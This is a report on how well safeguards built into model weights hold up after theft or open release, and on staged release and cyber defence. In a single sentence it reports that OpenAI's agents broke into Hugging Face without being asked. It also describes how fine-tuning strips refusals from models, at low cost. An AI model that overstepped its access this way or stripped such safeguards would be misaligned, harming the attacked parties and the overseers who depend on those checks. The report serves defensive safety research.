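A copied model keeps only the safeguards that its developer built into the weights beforehand. Most research on these safeguards is about open-weight models, whose developers know that they will lose control of them. The developer of a closed model who plans for theft also needs to know what a copy can do once somebody has trained its refusals away, and whether anything would make the copy less dangerous. Researchers can study both questions on published models before a theft happens.

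### Three ways to build a safeguard in

Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to help anyone make a virus more infectious. It can filter the training data, leaving out the papers that explain how, so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to find the papers and teach the model.

The developer can also train the model on all the data and then try to remove the dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Typically, the developer trains the finished model to perform badly on dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. But the knowledge may still be in the weights, in which case a little further training can bring it back.

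In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning works slowly or damages the model. The developer can use this to protect trained refusals or to make unlearning last longer.

### Leaving the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to see how well filtering works. (This is Kyle O'Brien, not the Joe O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.) They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biological weapons. They used a public set of exam questions on neighbouring subjects, such as the genetics of large viruses, as a safer stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

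The filter had up to two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those that contained enough of them. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. For part of the data, a small language model then read the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

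Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. They did much worse on the specialist questions, and no better than guessing in the harder of two formats.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences added after training. They also still lacked this knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the same fine-tuning quickly undid one of the leading defences. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

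Ten thousand training steps are a modest barrier to a deliberate attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They put more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training material. The exam questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and their simulated attacker got the texts for free. A real attacker would have to assemble something similar on a more dangerous subject, though nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

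The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions test what a model remembers, not whether it could guide somebody through laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues tried hard to break their defence, but they point out that a different attack might work better.

Filtering training data also seems better at keeping a model from learning dangerous facts than at preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because explaining how to alter a virus takes precise facts found in few documents, while being abusive takes no rare knowledge. If they're right, filtering does little against scams and harassment.

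The researchers also tried teaching a model falsehoods about dangerous biology so that it would confidently give wrong answers. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with biology in general and so better at guessing.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

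The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine, or pastes in a paper, may restore much of the missing ability.

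A defence called circuit breaking partly compensates for this. It trains the model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing, and models trained this way failed to answer even when the text they were given contained the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied such text, they overcame every defence they tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

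How much this matters depends on what the model adds. If a simple search turns up the answer, the attacker could read it without a model. The danger is greater when the answer is scattered across many papers and the attacker can't judge which ones to trust. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model with little knowledge of virology might also search it badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models, though the value of filtering depends heavily on the answer.

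### Training that is supposed to resist tampering

Defences added after training have a poor record. Their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them. One step can cover several examples, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Unlearning does no better, and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples.

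People who design a defence are at a disadvantage when testing it, because they built it against the attacks they had in mind. In *TamperBench*, prepared for an August 2026 conference, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to give every defence the same hard test. They ran nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with added defences. For each kind they tried 40 settings, as a patient attacker might.

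The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge exam, because fine-tuning can leave a model willing to answer but too damaged to help. One model's exam score fell from 59% to 18% when they aimed only to raise its harmfulness score.

Every model failed. The worst result for each was above 0.74, and for most models with 7 to 8 billion weights it was between 0.86 and 0.90. In a few trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights had similar or higher scores, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

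The best-performing defence, TAR, lowered the worst score of one Llama model by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge exam, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got many more questions wrong, so few people would choose it over the original.

Hossain and colleagues did find a use for some of these defences. When they limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it achieved almost nothing against the full attack. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples in it so, like patches, it mostly benefits people who weren't trying to do harm.

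They tested refusals, but not models that lack the dangerous knowledge altogether. A high score also shows only that an answer looks useful, and the answer might not work. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), defences against fine-tuning can fail even against simpler attacks that involve no training, as long as the model still has the knowledge. This is a good reason for developers to prefer models that lack the knowledge over models that refuse to share it, where that is practical.

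### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

A filter that deletes whole documents misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless ones, and a stricter filter deletes more useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead remove individual words and phrases and keep the rest of the document. Their models lose less useful knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge.

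In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the deleted documents in training. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical of the deleted documents.

They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one, as measured by how well it predicted medical papers. The table gives the number of tokens in millions:

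| Size of model (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, while unlearning after training lengthened the attack by only about half. Suppression's advantage grew with each increase in model size, but leading models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested, so it's far from certain that the trend continues.

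In absolute terms, though, two million tokens is little text, about 0.01% of what the largest model learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack used that much in fewer than 70 steps. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. The two tests set very different standards for failure. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were small and presumably knew little medicine, so filtered models could catch up with them with little training, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested specialist facts. Still, it would be unwise to assume that filtered models in general can withstand 10,000 steps of attack.

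Filtering has also become the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Black and colleagues, who fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of such viruses and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. It isn't clear how close this brought Evo 2 to an unfiltered model, because nobody had trained one for comparison. Filtering probably protects less when the missing data is easy to obtain.

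### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars for computing, who could train the model further but couldn't have built it. They first reduced its refusals almost to zero without noticeably harming its abilities, then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking.

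#### Biology

The biology version could browse the web and had extra training on specialist problems. The researchers compared it with o3, an OpenAI model then available only as a hosted service, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally did better than the open-weight models, often by a small margin. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with browsing.

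Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from browsing. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a model can use information it hasn't memorised.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. This seems to have made little difference. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities and about twice as much biology in its training. Halving may leave too much behind, since a fact that appears in 50 papers will still appear in about 25. The comparison is weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two OpenAI models differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but its success may depend on how a developer does it.

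#### Hacking

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition puzzles that involve breaking into a program or decoding a message. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it remained behind o3. In simulated computer networks, no version completed the attack without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many failures, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would attract attention.

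#### The case for release

OpenAI judged the release acceptable for two main reasons. First, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions fell short of the company's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Second, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss, so its release would add little to what attackers could get elsewhere.

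The first reason depends on how hard the researchers tried. They had OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, but their training data was limited and they used fairly simple tools. They acknowledge that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable, but they didn't try it.

The second reason becomes less reassuring the more often developers use it. If they accept each new model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can make very dangerous abilities public without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their comparison probably somewhat overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because they gave those models neither the malicious training nor the same tools.

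Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured itself against a changing standard and made the decision without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published comparable models within weeks without presenting similar tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it this way before release. So OpenAI deserves credit for running the test at all, even though it was judging its own product.

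OpenAI used the same threshold for gpt-oss as for its hosted models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open developer should react to earlier warning signs, because it can't add controls after release. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, helped write the framework, so this view isn't limited to people who oppose open release.

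The findings on hacking went out of date quickly. In August 2025, the best models still struggled to carry out a complete attack without help. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked.

### Why cybersecurity is harder than biology

Few users need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, and the papers that explain it are a small part of the literature, so a developer can leave them out of the training data and still sell a good general assistant. The loss falls mainly on people in nearby fields, such as vaccine researchers. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, for example, error rose by 4.09 points on their scale for the medical questions they were trying to suppress, 0.59 for biology questions and 0.16 for general knowledge. Filtering alone had already raised the biology error by 0.44.

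In cybersecurity, it is much harder to find training data to leave out, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to understand how an attacker would exploit it. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to recognise malicious commands and decode hidden traffic. If Z.ai had trained the model without any text about attacks, it would presumably have been much less useful to the investigators. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as offensive hacking and defensive security.

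A further difficulty is that a model may become a better hacker as its developer makes it a better programmer, even if the developer never adds another text about hacking. This would happen if models are held back by a lack of persistence and general skill with computers, as the gpt-oss test suggests. The model in that test failed at hacking mostly for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, using its tools badly or giving up too early, and further training on hacking puzzles barely helped.

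Developers have little commercial reason to stop that. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between safety and usefulness with coding, because strong coding abilities are valuable to honest customers but also help attackers. A hosting company can keep the ability and try to judge who is using it, as the verified access schemes do, but it can't do this once the weights have been released or stolen. Built-in safeguards against hacking are currently little more than refusals, which Hossain and colleagues could remove from every model they tried.

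### How much this helps after a theft

Built-in ignorance gives a closed developer some protection against theft, but how much depends on the thief. A state able to steal a leading model probably has its own biologists and can collect the missing papers. Ignorance would be a greater obstacle to a novice who downloads the model after the thief has published it. Refusals, even with the best tamper-resistant training, might delay a capable thief by a day or two, barely enough time for the developer to work out what the thief took.

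O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of its model and connect the model to a database on the subject only when a trusted user needs it. Closed developers have this option, but open developers don't. Vaccine researchers would keep most of the benefit. If the developer stored the database separately, someone who copied the weights wouldn't automatically get it. The thief could still supply papers from elsewhere, but would have to find them first. This would work less well for hacking, since a database can't hold the general programming skill that makes a model good at it.

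Outsiders can't easily tell which closed models have such protection. In 2025 several leading developers said publicly that they filtered harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. If somebody stole one of these models, the developer might know what harmful knowledge the copy lacked, but a government deciding whom to warn would have to ask the developer.

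## Giving defenders time and tools before a capability spreads

Defenders can also reduce the harm a model does by protecting whatever people might attack with it. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, nobody can break in through that flaw, whether they use a hosted, stolen or published model. The company doesn't need to know which model the attackers have or where it is running. But fixes take time, so it helps if defenders find out what a new model can do before attackers get one as good.

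### Protecting the targets

Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it to the maintainers, who look after its code. The maintainers write a repair and publish it as an update, which every organisation that uses the program then has to install. A published update also helps attackers, as patches for open models do.

Some organisations can't install updates quickly. A hospital, for example, may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve new software before installing it. In the meantime, the hospital can disconnect the scanner from the internet, require staff to confirm their identity with a second device, and keep logs that would reveal an intruder. A warning helps the hospital decide which systems to protect first, if someone there has time to act on it.

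Defenders against biological weapons can control the materials needed to make them. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses and check who the customer is. An attacker with good instructions from a model still needs the DNA, but may find a company that doesn't screen its orders or may disguise what the order is for.

### Project Glasswing

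When a developer releases a model in stages, to larger and larger groups, defenders can use the early stages to prepare, and the developer can stop if something goes wrong. A developer that plans to publish the weights can do this too, by offering the model as a hosted service for some months first.

Anthropic chose a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From 7 April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access under the name Project Glasswing. They included Cloudflare and Cisco, whose products much of the internet depends on. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Even so, an unauthorised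 group was using the model from the first day.

By 22 May, the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired.

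A company that finds a flaw in its own code can often repair it quickly. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Repairs are slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned that software itself, and a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows what had become of the findings by 2 November:

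| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In May the share was 14% (75 of 530), counting only serious flaws. Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow, since maintainers were still early in the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor flaws and many recent reports, but maintainers clearly haven't caught up. Some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers release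 an update, even if few people have installed it.

#### A harsher count

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which software flaws attackers exploit, thinks the project has achieved little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. VulnCheck's researcher noticed a mismatch between the two records in September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), and the reason for it still isn't clear. VulnCheck also compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings. This makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't repair flaws nobody has told them about, though the backlog of unreported flaws is itself a problem.

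The criticism of the reports' quality is more convincing. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

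Anthropic's 94.2% figure for valid findings covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. It also includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A maintainer who receives a batch of unreviewed reports should expect a much lower share to be useful.

By November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But if the project was working, maintainers would have repaired many of these flaws before attackers found them, so the low number doesn't establish whether Anthropic exaggerated.

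Anthropic has since shifted some of its effort from finding flaws to dealing with them. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it released a scanner that maintainers can request, and they sort the results themselves. The scanner gets reports out faster, but it moves the sorting from paid security firms to the volunteers who were already short of time.

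### How far open models lag behind

A staged release gives defenders a lead only until someone publishes an equally capable model. To estimate how long that takes, researchers usually give open and closed models the same tests, match an open model with a closed one that scored about as well, and count the months between their release dates.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole break-in. Breaking into one network takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. The research group Epoch AI published an estimate in May from an index that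 combines many kinds of test, and its *Open-weight models* has an October estimate for hacking alone.

| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's tests in all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
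| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | The best since January 2026 | The best at the time | 4 months on average |

The estimates differ partly because the tests require different skills. In AISI's networks, a model that is good at single tasks can still lose track of a long plan, and AISI can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lost track or because it didn't know how to do the next step. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the single tasks, but in the 32-step network it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI regards its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

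The closed models' uneven progress also affects the figures. Suppose closed models barely improve for three months and then improve sharply. An open model that doesn't quite match the sharp improvement scores about the same as closed models from the start of those three months, so its lag looks three months longer than if it had scored slightly higher. Public tests can make the lag look too short, because developers may have trained their models on similar questions. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models a little, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

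AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models have been catching up. It is uncertain whether they will continue to do so. Mythos Preview and another closed model, GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict when open models will match them. GLM-5.3 was available by early October, and Epoch AI's estimate implies that closed models had reached its level by early April at the latest. None of these estimates clearly shows an open model equal to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

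### Whether the lead is long enough

Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Organisations take much longer to install the repair. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the credit-rating firm Moody's found a median installation time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws. Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws published over the previous two years, so organisations may have become faster since.

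The two weeks and the 87 days add up to 101 days, which is only a rough guide because the figures come from different sets of flaws. If an open model had matched Mythos Preview four months after 7 April, a maintainer would have had to hear about a flaw by 28 April for a typical organisation to be safe in time. If the open model had taken seven months, the deadline would have been 29 July. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious open-source flaws and had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported. A four-month lead would have been too short for those 827, and a seven-month lead would have been enough only if Anthropic had reported them within about two months. Even then, some repairs could have come too late, because half take longer than the median.

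Attackers can move much faster than this. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study by the security company Rapid7 of 43 serious flaws that attackers newly began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. On average, exploitation began three days after the flaws became public. Attackers never use most flaws, so the average organisation isn't in trouble after three days. But an organisation that takes 87 days to fix one of these 43 flaws is exposed for about 12 weeks while attackers are using it.

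A head start of four to seven months therefore mainly helps organisations that already repair flaws promptly. For the others, Anthropic recommends precautions that help even when a repair is late, such as stricter default settings and a second proof of identity at login. A hospital can start on these before anyone has found the flaws.

### The case for giving everyone access

Microsoft's open letter of July 2026 argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic's own assessment partly supports this. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence, and by then it had selected about 200. Published weights would be available to the rest on the same day, including a water company in a country where Anthropic has no partners.

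The letter also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If one provider goes down, is hacked or changes its terms, every defender who depends on it is affected at once, as happened when Anthropic had to switch off two models in June. AISI worries about open release, but some of its own safety research requires access to weights, which gives some support to the letter's argument about outside scrutiny.

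The signatories include more than just companies that build on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose best models are closed, signed after the letter first appeared. Google is on the current list. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies' support for open models was genuine.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is more about dependence than defence. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can check what they are doing. Countries that can't train large models would depend even more on foreign companies. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the processors AI needs, according to research that Gomes cites. Gomes also points out that customers have used developers' own fine-tuning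 services to remove the safeguards of closed models, once with ten examples and for less than $0.20.

Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. In a 2025 survey, for example, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get round bans, but not that the bans increased the total harm. A developer can also close its fine-tuning service, but it can't stop people from fine-tuning published weights. Gomes wants chips that record or limit what people run on them, and doesn't defend unconditional openness. These chips might allow some control over open models in future, but wouldn't affect processors people already own.

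### The case for holding back

Critics reply that attackers get the same model on the same day and can use it sooner. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues in the same article that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Delangue is right that defenders can share what works, but the hospital still has to install it.

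Glasswing also supports the critics' argument. Its partners had an excellent model and very few rivals had anything similar, yet open-source maintainers still couldn't keep up with the reports of flaws. Giving everyone the model would have produced more reports, while attackers would have needed only one unrepaired flaw. Wider access would help more if the new users also wrote repairs, as many Glasswing partners do with Mythos Preview. The benefit therefore depends on whether the people with access maintain the code themselves.

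A lack of access also seems to hold back some attackers. Moody's thinks high computing costs and restrictions on leading models currently limit the use of AI in large attacks, but expects these barriers to be temporary.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because a mistaken release can't be undone. They want developers to open a model in stages, as evidence accumulates that they can manage its risks. A developer that waits too long can still publish later. Defenders and other users lose out in the meantime, but that loss is usually easier to put right than a release that turns out to be dangerous.

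This is a strong argument for delaying the release of a dangerous new ability by some months. It is a weaker argument for keeping a model closed indefinitely, because other developers may publish something similar. Özcan and colleagues themselves note that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Once that happens, the first company's caution no longer protects anyone, and what matters is how defenders used the delay.

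### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. A capable open model may add a lot compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with an open model released a month earlier. Small additions also accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned when OpenAI published gpt-oss. If each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5%, the harm ends up about 63% higher.

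GLM-5.2 was about as good at separate hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling for four months. Its release therefore gave attackers no clearly new hacking ability, but it let them use that ability where nobody could monitor them or close their account. CAISI found that its safeguards were also loose enough to let agents develop tools for exploiting flaws. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 was also cheaper at advertised prices, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved.

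Supporters of open weights should measure the benefits against the same baseline. Defenders could also buy Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 helped those who couldn't afford the closed model or who, like Hugging Face in July, needed one that ran in-house and answered their questions. A copy of Mythos Preview published in April would have given attackers and most defenders capabilities they couldn't get from any model available to them.

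#### Cyberattacks

The case for open release is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a model to find and fix the same flaws an attacker would find. It is weakest for old equipment that nobody updates and for abandoned software.

There is little sign so far that AI has caused a wave of successful attacks. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as an operational part of an attack, and Rapid7's Christiaan Beek says that exploitation hasn't risen to match the explosion in flaws discovered with AI, as Pogorelec reports. The 8% figure may understate AI's role, since an attack often leaves no trace of which model, if any, the attacker used. It also doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

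The evidence lacks a comparison of attacks and repairs before and after a major open release. Without one, both sides can point to real cases, but neither can say which effect is larger.

#### Biological weapons

Wide access helps defenders much less in biology because, as Dario Amodei argued in reply to the open letter, defences there can take years to roll out. A DNA company can screen its orders without the weights of the model a customer used, though researchers may want a capable model to look for gaps in the screening.

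AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and solving problems in laboratory work. GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how much more often a novice would succeed in making a weapon with a model than without one, which neither result shows.

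The estimates of the lag in hacking don't fill this gap, since AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. Staged release would also have to last longer here. Four to seven months is enough to repair a lot of software and to improve screening at some DNA companies, but probably not enough to prepare a country for a new disease. The critics' argument about irreversible mistakes is strongest here, because one successful attack could kill a great many people.

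#### Abusive imagery

When someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a real person, the target has no vulnerability to fix. Websites can take the pictures down and block further uploads of the same files, but only after the harm has begun, and the blocks don't catch new pictures. So a head start helps defenders little, although websites could use it to train software that recognises a new model's images.

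Access to the weights wouldn't protect the people in the pictures either. Researchers might use the weights to build better detectors, but open image models mainly benefit artists and businesses who have nothing to do with defence. The letter's argument that defenders need comparable models therefore hardly applies here.

One more release may nevertheless add little risk, because people already have many open models that can make a fake nude image of a woman from a photograph or a plain prompt. A model would add more risk if it were much easier to use, needed fewer photographs of the victim or made convincing video. There seem to be no good figures on how many more victims a particular release has led to, and they would be hard to collect because many victims never learn that the pictures exist.
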